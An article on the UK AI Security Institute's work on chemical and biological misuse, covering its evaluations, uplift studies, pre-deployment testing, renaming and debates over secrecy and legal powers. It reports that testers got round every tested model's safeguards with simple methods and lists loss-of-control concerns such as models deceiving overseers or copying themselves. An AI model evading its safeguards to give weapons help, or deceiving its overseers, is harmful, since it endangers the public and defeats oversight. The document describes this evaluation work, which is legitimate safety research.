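# Chemical and biological misuse in the research agenda and strategy of the UK AI Security Institute

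## How chemical and biological misuse entered the institute's remit, 2023–2024

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research body that tests advanced AI systems, mainly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and studies the harm they could do. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025. From the beginning it has worked on chem-bio misuse, in which people use AI to help develop, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons.

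During 2023 and 2024, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026, ministers announced in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet that they would divide DSIT's functions among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office. In October, AISI still described itself on its website as a directorate of DSIT.

AISI studies models and passes on what it finds, but it is not a regulator, and the company that built a model decides whether to release it. AISI also cannot insist on seeing a model before its release. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to compel access and relies on the companies' goodwill. They cite the events of September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American developers to hold new models back from AISI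 until US agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed after 17 days.

AISI's main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how well its protections work. An evaluation done before the developer releases a model is called pre-deployment testing. Chemistry and biology are difficult to test because much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A model that can work out why an experiment keeps failing helps a medical laboratory but could also help a poisoner. A high score in biology therefore does not show, on its own, how much danger the model adds.

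For that, researchers try to measure uplift: how much better people do a task with an AI system than with existing tools such as internet search. Suppose that forty people who have never repaired a bicycle must each fix a slipping gear. Twenty of them may use a search engine, and the other twenty may use an AI model as well. If 8 people in the first group succeed and 13 in the second, the uplift is 25 percentage points. If both groups do equally well, the uplift is zero, even if the model answered every question about gears correctly. (With groups this small, a difference of five people could easily be luck, which is one reason why good uplift studies are slow and expensive.)

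### From the Taskforce to the institute

AISI grew out of a team that the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. On 7 September 2023 the team took the name Frontier AI Taskforce and published its first progress report. The report, which did not mention chemistry, gave two examples of how a growing ability could become a threat (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). An AI system that approached human skill at writing software could worsen cybersecurity threats, and one that became better at modelling biology could worsen biosecurity threats.

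The Taskforce also announced an advisory board, and said it wanted national security figures on it because several of the risks were national security matters. Three of the first seven members worked in that field: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were two AI researchers, a senior doctor and the Prime Minister's representative for the coming AI Safety Summit. The board had links to the people who track weapons threats, but none of the published biographies mentions expertise in chemical or biological weapons. Outside partners supplied some of the missing expertise. The Taskforce's chair, Hogarth (2023), reported that by 30 October it had 11 partner organisations, whose subjects included biosecurity.

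That same month, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) added chemistry to biology. It was a discussion paper for the summit and did not represent official policy. Its section on misuse includes the heading "Dual Use Science risks", which is close to the name AISI gave the whole domain in 2025. The law firm Wiggin, summarising the paper for clients, listed the development of biological or chemical weapons among its examples of misuse.

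The government used the Bletchley Park summit at the start of November to turn the Taskforce into a permanent institute. The founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise" to the UK and humanity from sudden advances in AI. Its scope covered both safety and security. DSIT defined safety as understanding and preventing harms of any sort from AI, including deliberate ones, and security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, disruption and theft. Under these definitions, someone asking a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon was a safety problem. The scope also included narrow systems, built for a single task, where the potential for harm was high, so it could cover a specialised biology model.

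DSIT expected the first evaluations to cover four areas:

1. Dual-use capabilities: how far a model could help malicious actors, for instance with cyber-crime, biological or chemical science, persuasion, large-scale disinformation or the acquisition of weapons.
2. Societal impacts: psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, bias and discrimination, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions.
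3. System safety and security: how well a model's safeguards, the technical measures that stop it from giving harmful help, stand up to determined attack, and what might strengthen them.
4. Loss of control: whether a system could deceive the people overseeing it, copy itself or adapt to their attempts to intervene.

Chemical and biological misuse falls under the first area, but the risk also depends on the third, because a capable model is of little use to an attacker if its safeguards work. DSIT also said that only governments could run some national security tests, because they involve sensitive knowledge.

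Biological and chemical science was at this stage one of five items on the list. Three months later AISI shortened the list. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published on 9 February 2024, lists two misuse workstreams, chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence. AISI chose them because both could lead to large-scale harm. More generally, it began with risks that it judged significant and plausible, and for which it had in-house expertise or could find a partner that did.

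The February document also reported mixed early findings. AISI had compared language models with web search across several kinds of misuse. In many cases the two gave users broadly the same information, though the models were sometimes faster. In a few cases a model could coach the user and help fix problems as they came up, which a search engine cannot do. But the models were also often wrong, and AISI thought they might leave a novice worse off. A separate test of 101 microbiology questions measured knowledge rather than uplift, and accuracy rose from about 5% for models from 2021 to 60% for those from 2023.

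### The May 2024 evaluation

AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, from tests it had run in April on five language models already in public use. AISI (2024) identified the models only by colour. A reporter noted in Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) that outsiders could not tell whether they were the companies' latest versions.

The chemistry and biology test consisted of more than 600 expert-written questions, which AISI kept private. Some were worded as a novice might ask them, with misconceptions that a good answer has to correct. Others were worded as a specialist in a hurry might ask them, with jargon and obscure topics. The models had to write out their answers rather than pick from a list. For comparison, AISI put questions from each set to people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an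 hour on each question.

| Question set | What an answer requires | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Basic biology | Textbook knowledge that is widely available online | Two experts per question |
| Advanced biology | Knowledge from particular papers or from laboratory work | Eleven experts, each answering a portion |
| Advanced chemistry | Knowledge from particular papers or from laboratory work | Three experts per question |
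| Automating biology | Detailed understanding of laboratory robots and remotely operated laboratories | Three experts per question |

Most of the models did about as well as the experts. Basic biology was the easiest set. The Green model was slightly weaker than the experts, and the Yellow model gave incomplete or partly complete answers more often than the experts did. On some topics a model beat the experts, as the Purple model did on advanced biology questions that called for new experimental ideas. The models fell short on other topics. When AISI asked for code to run laboratory robots, they sometimes invented functions that do not exist.

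AISI graded the answers with another language model, which it had tuned to agree with human graders. On answers held back for checking, less than 1% of the time the model marked as correct an answer that humans had judged incorrect, so lenient marking probably did not inflate the headline result. The model was much less reliable on partly correct answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match, was 0.52 between the model and humans, compared with 0.8 between one human and another. The verdict on the Yellow model is therefore less certain, because it depended on partly correct answers. The human baseline was also limited, since most of the comparisons relied on two or three people.

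AISI described this as a test of knowledge retrieval. The comparison with experts shows how hard the questions were, but not what a beginner could have achieved with or without the model's help. The result did establish that anyone with access to some of these chatbots could get answers of roughly expert quality in two fields where that matters for security. AISI has reported that models have since passed that level by a wide margin.

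In the same exercise, AISI tested the safeguards of four of the models by asking them openly harmful questions on a range of subjects. Most of the models usually refused, although the Green model complied with up to 28% of AISI's private set of questions. When AISI used fairly simple methods to get round the safeguards, every model answered almost every question at least once in five attempts. These methods did not noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects.

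For its next round, AISI planned harder chemistry and biology tests that would require a model to plan and carry out scientific work in many steps. It was also running uplift studies as randomised controlled trials, and working with government experts on the capabilities of most concern to national security. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) goes beyond short questions and describes a method for judging how useful a model is as an assistant to a working scientist. The interest in multi-step work came from a concern about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth wrote that current worries were mostly about models that supply sensitive knowledge, like a more advanced and uncensored search engine, but that agents might help a malicious person act on that knowledge.

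### Biology in the pre-deployment tests

The five models in the May exercise were already on the market, but AISI had announced in its third progress report, early in 2024, that it had also begun testing models before release. In *Our First Year*, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that it had evaluated 16 models by November. They listed chemical and biological misuse among the subjects of AISI's standard sets of tests.

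Two pre-deployment tests from that autumn have public reports that name biology as a subject, and AISI ran both jointly with its American counterpart. The first was of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, and the second was of OpenAI's o1, released in December. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, both institutes examined biological capabilities, but AISI was not publishing its findings in that domain. The same notice appears in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. AISI did publish its scores for hacking and software tasks in both cases. Ilott and Leung's general explanation for such gaps was that the results often contain sensitive material.

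The American half of the work is public. On multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks, the upgraded Sonnet did about as well as comparable models and, in most instances, significantly worse than human experts. It improved with access to bioinformatics software and at times beat the experts. The o1 model was level with the best comparable models and also improved with the software. These results contrast with those of May, when AISI found older models on a par with PhD holders. The two institutes used different questions and human baselines, and a finding of "expert level" performance applies only to the particular test used.

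### Why chemistry and biology share a workstream

By the end of 2024, official language routinely paired chemical and biological risk. Ilott and Leung recount that at the Seoul summit in May, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without appropriate mitigations. The agreed text singled out capabilities related to chemical and biological weapons. But the government did not explain why the two belong together in either the founding paper or the February document.

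There are practical reasons to treat chemical and biological misuse together. Chemists and biologists share many laboratory techniques, and toxins and medicines lie on the border between the disciplines. Attackers in both fields face similar obstacles, since they need a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill that is hard to write down. Evaluators in both fields therefore want to know whether a model helps someone overcome these obstacles, and they can use the same kinds of test to find out.

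Critics of pairing chemical and biological misuse point out that the potential scale of harm differs. A released pathogen can multiply and spread from person to person, so a small quantity could in principle start a pandemic. A chemical cannot reproduce, so the damage it does depends on how much of it someone makes and releases. Some people conclude that biology should get most of the attention, while some chemists conclude that chemistry needs its own tests. If most designers of "chem-bio" evaluations are biologists, they will tend to focus on pathogens and overlook the difficult parts of chemistry, such as planning a synthesis, fixing a process that has gone wrong, or scaling up from laboratory to industrial quantities. A quiz about a fixed list of dangerous substances would not test these skills, because a model can correctly identify a compound as toxic and still be no help to anyone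 trying to produce it.

The argument against putting biology first is that a chemical attack can be grave without being as harmful as a pandemic. Practical difficulties have limited the harm from past attempts at chemical terrorism, and a good AI assistant might help attackers overcome them. The call for separate chemical and biological tests is less disputed. A single team can run both using the same graders, software and uplift study designs, provided that it employs enough chemists and writes enough chemistry questions.

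AISI's published work from 2024 partly supports the critics on that last point. Three of the four question sets in May were about biology, and the reports on the two joint pre-deployment tests list biological capabilities but no chemical ones. However, AISI reported its chemistry results separately in May, and it now keeps separate private question sets for chemistry and biology, each with its own expert baseline. The models have outperformed the experts by a wider margin in biology, which a single combined score would hide.

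## Why the institute says governments should do this testing

The official case for government testing begins with a conflict of interest. A company that has spent heavily on a model and wants to release it before its rivals has reasons to conclude that it is safe. In September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce wanted "a neutral third party" to develop the tests because AI companies would otherwise be marking their own homework. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, repeated the phrase a month later in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), saying that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that they had incentives to build the best models as quickly as possible. In AISI's founding paper, DSIT added that the companies' safety research followed no common standard and that nobody outside could verify the results.

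This is a good argument for independent testing, but a university, a charity or an auditing firm could also be independent. Sunak and DSIT argued for government testing mainly on grounds of secrecy. Sunak said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and DSIT explained that such evaluations require "access to very sensitive knowledge". Sunak also argued that only nation states have the authority to keep their people safe. He still held that view in 2026, when he told The New York Times that checking the companies was "the job of democratic institutions" (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

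*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, explains what the sensitive knowledge is for. A test score means little until someone has mapped how the capability it measures could lead to an actual attack, including the steps involved and who would take them. AISI calls this risk modelling. Doing it in detail often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and about threat actors, the people or groups who might attempt an attack. AISI wrote that state-backed evaluators have "unique capability and expertise" to use such information.

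The 2024 wording is weaker than the "only governments" wording of 2023. In the same post, AISI assumed that "governments or other third parties" would carry out independent evaluations, and it presented national security expertise as an extra benefit of having a state body do them. On the 2024 view, a private laboratory can run a national security evaluation, which the 2023 view ruled out, but a state evaluator with access to intelligence can probably design a better one.

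The weaker claim is much easier to defend. Governments routinely clear private defence contractors to see secret material, so secrecy alone does not require the testers to be civil servants. The Taskforce itself used outside partners in 2023, including Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy, and the research organisation RAND.

AISI also argued that repeated evaluations help a government see how quickly capabilities are changing and prepare for the consequences. This reason has little to do with secrecy. For this purpose, a government needs the results and enough skilled staff to interpret them, but it could buy many of the tests.

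### From a risk model to a report

To illustrate the role of the secret knowledge, suppose a guild of clockmakers wants to know whether an AI model would help amateurs copy its most valuable clock.

1. **Risk model.** The guild lists what a copyist has to do: find plans, buy parts, assemble the clock and adjust it until it keeps time. Its private records of past attempts show that most amateurs fail at the adjustment. These records correspond to classified intelligence. Without them, an outsider who knew a great deal about clocks might have tested the assembly instead.
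2. **Proxy task.** The guild does not want to teach anyone to adjust the valuable clock, so it substitutes an ordinary clock with a similar fault. Specialist knowledge matters here, because expert clockmakers must check that skill with the ordinary clock carries over to the valuable one.
3. **Baseline.** The guild gives the ordinary clock to 50 amateurs who may use internet search but no AI model. Ten of them fix it, a success rate of 20%.
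4. **Capability threshold.** Before it tests the model, the guild decides that a success rate of 50% with the model's help should lead to stronger safeguards. To choose that number it has to estimate how many people want to copy the clock and how persistent they are, so it uses its private records again.
5. **Report.** Another 50 amateurs try the task with the model's help, and 30 of them succeed. That is 60%, which is above the threshold. The guild announces the result but keeps the task secret, because a description of it would tell copyists which step protects the clock.

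The guild needs its secrets only to design the test and interpret the result. It could hire an outside firm to recruit the amateurs, supervise them and count the successes. The work could be divided the same way in chemistry and biology, as long as the proxy task does not itself reveal anything sensitive.

AISI wants to link each capability threshold to a set of evaluations and decide in advance which results would count as crossing it. In October 2024, it had only begun to identify thresholds. It also wanted its tests to reflect the people described in its risk model. To assess the risk from an inexperienced attacker, for instance, evaluators can use questions that real beginners have put to an AI system.

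### How testing works under time pressure and secrecy

Evaluators often have little time before a release. In 2024 AISI was piloting three tiers of testing, in which a worrying or surprising result leads to slower, more thorough work.

| Tier | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days to run; 1–2 weeks including checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out the model's full abilities, new attacks on its safeguards and some probing by experts | 1–2 weeks |
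| Elevated | Extensive probing by experts, sometimes with an uplift study | Several weeks |

Testing a model through all three tiers could take a month or more. To save time, AISI designs its experiments and drafts the reports before it receives the model. It was also considering doing most of the work on an earlier version that closely resembled the final one.

The weak point of the system is its first tier, the automated tests. If they miss a dangerous ability, the model may never reach the experts who would have noticed it. AISI acknowledged that it did not know how reliably the automated tests predict the results of the slower ones.

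Evaluators also need more access than the public will have. AISI wanted a "helpful-only" version of each model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch safeguards off and train the model further. Without these, a low score might only mean that the model had refused to answer. AISI also wanted developers to guarantee that they would not log its tests, since the logs would reveal its questions.

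AISI also restricts information internally. It divides staff into groups with different levels of access, keeps a list of names for each group, and shares information only with people who need it. It gives a code name to each main AI company and to each pre-deployment exercise.

AISI had not settled what to tell a developer when a finding involves national security. A full account would help the company fix the problem, but it could also reveal to employees without clearance, most of them in another country, what the British government knows about a way to make a weapon. If the warning were vague, the company might block a whole area of legitimate science or might not believe the warning.

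Weaknesses in safeguards seem easier to discuss. According to The New York Times, AISI's red team attacks models to find such weaknesses and passes its results to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

### What AISI looks for in a virologist

The August 2026 job advert *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* gives a more recent view of how AISI combines science with secret work. It describes a chem-bio team of machine learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts, policy specialists and generalists, but does not mention chemists.

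The virologist would help decide what AISI tests and interpret the results, including judging whether an answer is scientifically meaningful or only sounds plausible, and whether a theoretical danger is also a practical one. AISI wanted someone who could work under classified constraints where necessary. The successful applicant needs Security Check clearance before starting and must also undergo Developed Vetting, a higher level that usually requires about ten years' residence in the UK. AISI said that over the next twelve months the team would "hugely scale" the range and complexity of its evaluations and research, and work more closely with AI companies, the biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries, and the security services.

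The advert fits the 2024 claim better than the 2023 one. Universities and hospitals train virologists, and AISI does not expect applicants to have clearance already. It can offer them clearance, regular contact with the security services and direct access to ministers, which a private laboratory would struggle to match.

Despite these advantages, being part of government makes it harder for AISI to hire. The residence requirement rules out many foreign specialists in a field that has few. Pay is another obstacle, although AISI's salaries are high for the civil service, with most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money, and that many of its staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

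### Expert testers outside government

The record of SecureBio, an American non-profit, is hard to reconcile with the claim that only governments can do this work. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert questions for AI models, and several other biology tests that it keeps private. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its evaluations in documents about their models or risk management. SecureBio has also assessed models before release and briefed national security officials. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, has commissioned work from it, as has the EU AI Office, through a contract in which SecureBio takes part.

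SecureBio may also have been more closely involved than AISI in how companies build their models. It gave developers lists of dangerous biological topics to remove from their training data, and Mueller and Donoughe say this work directly influenced the design of several leading models. According to The New York Times, AISI's researchers are not told how the top models are trained. They may therefore find that a model performs badly on a dangerous subject without being able to tell whether the developer removed the relevant data or trained the model to withhold the information.

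A defender of AISI can reply that SecureBio is less independent. It earns money by licensing its evaluations to AI companies, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* records that this industry body supported the virology test through its AI Safety Fund. This does not make the test a bad one, but an evaluator that depends on developers for income has a reason to stay on good terms with them. (AISI has a similar reason, because it depends on them for access.)

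The more important reply is that even Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk. Governments hold most of the information about who is trying to obtain a weapon and what has stopped them so far, which would help to answer it. A sensible arrangement might therefore use tests from several organisations and have staff with security clearance interpret the results.

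### Access without power

Even a well-informed government evaluator may not solve the problem of companies judging the safety of their own models if those companies control its access and can ignore its findings. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026 (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models before their launch. According to the peer, some of these weaknesses could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have the legal power to delay or prevent a launch.

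The minister neither confirmed nor disputed this account. She said that AISI had tested both models and that the government had advised companies on the risks. The exchange does not show how serious the weaknesses were, or whether Anthropic had reduced them before the launch.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies data and AI, has proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group praised AISI's technical ability but thought its findings had too little connection to regulatory action.

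Ministers have defended the voluntary system mainly by saying that it works. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI already received early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In August he told Paul Sandle of Reuters that AISI had access to almost every frontier model before deployment, and he did not rule out regulation.

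This defence has some merit. AISI wants regular technical discussions with the people who know a model best, and a law that forces a company to hand over a model cannot easily force its engineers to be frank. Companies might also tell AISI less if it could block a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal partly avoids this problem by giving the powers to a regulator, but companies would still be careful about what they told AISI if they expected it to pass the information on.

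However, goodwill is unreliable in the cases that matter most, because a company is least likely to welcome testers when it is in a hurry or suspects they will find something serious. British legislation would help if a reluctant company wanted to sell its model in the UK. It would help less against a US government instruction like the one that interrupted AISI's access in September 2026.

### Secret results and public accountability

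In its founding paper for AISI, DSIT said that governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's secrecy. AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and the government does not always disclose which models it has tested. When asked in Parliament whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from four named companies, Narayan (2026) replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested.

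A parliamentary committee has also had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. In a letter of 7 September 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had taken until that week to confirm a meeting requested in July. AISI had then proposed a date in the recess, when members would be unavailable. The meeting was for an inquiry into AI and the future of work, so secrecy about weapons does not explain the delay.

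The usual reply is that an organisation can be accountable without publishing everything. Ministers answer to Parliament for AISI's conduct and spending, whereas voters have no say in who runs a private testing firm. AISI also publishes some of its research on chemical and biological misuse and general trends in its results. These are real advantages, but Parliament can hold ministers to account properly only if someone outside the government can check what they say. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already examines classified material from the intelligence agencies, and a similar body could review AISI's secret evaluations without making them public.

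AISI's own practices would also benefit from outside scrutiny. After a serious incident in its cyber testing in 2026, AISI disclosed what had happened and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It strengthened its security before resuming most of the work, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Private auditors

The United States is trying another way to avoid relying on AI companies to assess their own models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent committee of each company's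 board to review compliance by then. These pledges are voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

An auditor inside a company could see things that AISI cannot, such as training records, internal test results and the discussions that led to a release. It could also check whether the company had followed its own safety rules, which an evaluator who sees only the finished model can hardly do. But the company hires the auditor and may be able to replace it, so a milder form of the conflict of interest remains. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they work under laws and professional standards that AI auditing mostly lacks.

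For chem-bio misuse, a private auditor would also need to know which capabilities matter. The controls the White House described concern models that gain access to digital systems in unexpected ways, and the reported commitments do not mention chemical or biological weapons. An auditor could confirm that a company had run its biology tests and acted on the results, but without access to the intelligence needed to judge whether they were the right tests. Government evaluators could supply that judgement, and the auditors could check the internal records that AISI does not see. The British government has shown some interest in such outside checking. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to support AI verification, a new field that develops ways to check companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

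## The change of name from safety to security in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced AISI's new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. He said the change brought AISI into line with what most people would expect it to be doing. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he listed three things AISI's scientists were studying: whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, how it could help with cyber-attacks, and how it could undermine human control. He added that they were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias or discrimination.

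Kyle's evidence came from tests that AISI had run under its old name. He said that in 2024 models had for the first time shown PhD-level performance on chemistry and biology questions, and AISI had found ways round the safeguards of every model it tested. The questions measured knowledge, and he gave no figure for uplift.

Kyle also announced that AISI would assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as making images of child sexual abuse. Kyle had also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and to share the results with allies but not with the public. Open models matter for chem-bio misuse because anyone can download one and try to strip out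 its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. DSIT had already put open-source systems within AISI's scope in 2023, but the emphasis on country of origin seems to have been new. It came weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that Kyle mentioned in his speech as an example of sudden progress.

Kyle reported the change to Parliament on 24 February, in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (Kyle, 2025). Both gave the same examples of serious risks in the same order: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He told Parliament that other DSIT programmes were dealing with bias. He also warned that some risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them.

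The order of the list proves little, because AISI had put chemical and biological capabilities ahead of cyber offence in February 2024, while Ilott and Leung put cyber-attacks first that November. The more important change was that a cabinet minister now gave chem-bio misuse, previously one research subject among several, as the first reason for the institute's name.

### Three versions of the mission

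AISI has reworded its mission twice, and the first rewording came before the new name.

| Date | Mission | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | To "minimise surprise" to the country and to humanity from fast, unforeseen progress in AI | DSIT |
| October 2024 | To "equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems" | AI Security Institute, under its old name |
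| Current | To "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" | AI Security Institute |

The first rewording of AISI's mission was larger than the second. In 2023 the mission was to keep the UK and humanity from being caught off guard. By October 2024, while AISI was still called the Safety Institute, its mission was to inform governments.

The second rewording replaced "safety" with "risks", which suits the new name. "Risks" also suits chemical and biological misuse slightly better, because the danger depends on the attackers and the obstacles they face as well as on the model. AISI now also says it develops and tests mitigations, although research on making AI safer was already one of its functions in 2023. No version mentions weapons or security, so readers cannot tell from the wording how much of the work concerns chemistry and biology.

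### Whether the work changed

In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change", and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". In the written statement, Kyle said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. But the government also called the announcement a "reset", and Kyle said in a statement quoted in Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) that it was "doubling down" on the most serious risks.

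Hogarth's claim is true of the work on chemical and biological weapons, but only because the government had changed what it meant by "security". Chemical and biological misuse counted as a safety matter under the founding paper's definitions, but by 2025 ministers were calling it a security risk.

The claim of continuity is much weaker on bias. When Rishi Sunak set up AISI, he said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. In one bias experiment from its first months, AISI gave a language model profiles of teenagers and asked it for career advice. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian.

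AISI had already moved away from work on bias before the announcement. In October 2024 it did not list bias among its testing priorities. Its research on societal impacts covered manipulation and the quality of AI advice, and had begun to consider criminal misuse. Kyle made this shift explicit and ruled out a return to the earlier work.

That exclusion drew the sharpest criticism in Britain. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute feared a range of harms would go unaddressed and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Kyle gave a partial answer in his letter to Onwurah, pointing to DSIT's work on AI assurance and to the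 Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supported ways of reducing bias. He did not say anyone would take over AISI's own tests of frontier models for bias. Hansard shows that by November 2025 a minister was describing the Challenge in the past tense.

Some of the press went further and wrongly reported a retreat from work on the risk that humans could lose control of AI. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, wrote that AISI no longer appeared to be focusing on "AI running amok". The mistake is understandable, because Meyer's article first appeared before Kyle spoke and the press release does not mention loss of control. In the speech, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". AISI kept autonomous systems among its most serious risks in its research agenda of May 2025. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords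 that tracking AI's ability to evade human control was one of AISI's priorities, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Meyer also saw the new name as part of an effort to align with Donald Trump's administration. The timing is consistent with that view. That same week, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. This does not establish Kyle's motive, though, and chemical and biological weapons were an AISI priority well before Trump returned to office.

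Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticised the change from the opposite direction. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help organisations adopt the technology. But she agreed with ministers, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, that AISI had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons. Her agreement carries some weight because she thought that focus was too narrow. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared less about the name. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said in a statement published by MacKenzie in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

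Suspicion of the government's motives lasted into March 2026, when the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell complained that ministers had "conspicuously rebranded" AISI while shifting their language from safety to growth, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026). Kyle had indeed argued in Munich that the faster the government could keep the nation safe, the faster people could use AI to create wealth. But the previous government had similarly said in 2023 that safer AI would lead to wider adoption.

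In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Kyle did not mention the plan in the speech, the statement or the letter, and critics could have made more of this omission. He also assured his audience in Munich that testing was "not a barrier to market access". For chem-bio misuse, legal powers could matter more than AISI's name, because its access to models is still voluntary.

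### Dstl and the turn towards defence

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the Ministry of Defence's role. Khlaaf (2025) read the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence and national security. Several major AI companies had recently announced that their models would be used for these purposes. She argued that such use could itself endanger national security, because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the models and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data that a model was trained on.

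Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these dangers, but worried that it would do so superficially, in the name of security, and clear the systems for use before they were ready. She did not think the flaws could easily be patched. She thought the systems needed independent evaluation to the standard of safety-critical engineering, insulated from partnerships with industry. Governments that went ahead without it, she argued, would risk weakening the security they meant to strengthen, which the supposed benefits of AI could not justify.

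The first part of this argument does not fit the task Kyle gave Dstl in his speech. He asked Dstl to help find out whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, which is a different question from whether the model is reliable enough for an army to use. The government can want that answer without planning to use the model in defence. However, the press release described Dstl's role more loosely, as assessing "the risks posed by frontier AI", which could include the dangers Khlaaf had in mind.

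Her point about industry is harder to dismiss, and it also applies to chemistry and biology. In the same press release, the UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services and scientific research. A separate government unit had negotiated the agreement, but ministers were now hoping for economic benefits from a company whose models AISI tests. AISI does not certify any model as safe, which reduces the risk of premature official approval, but a minister or a company can still cite its tests as reassurance.

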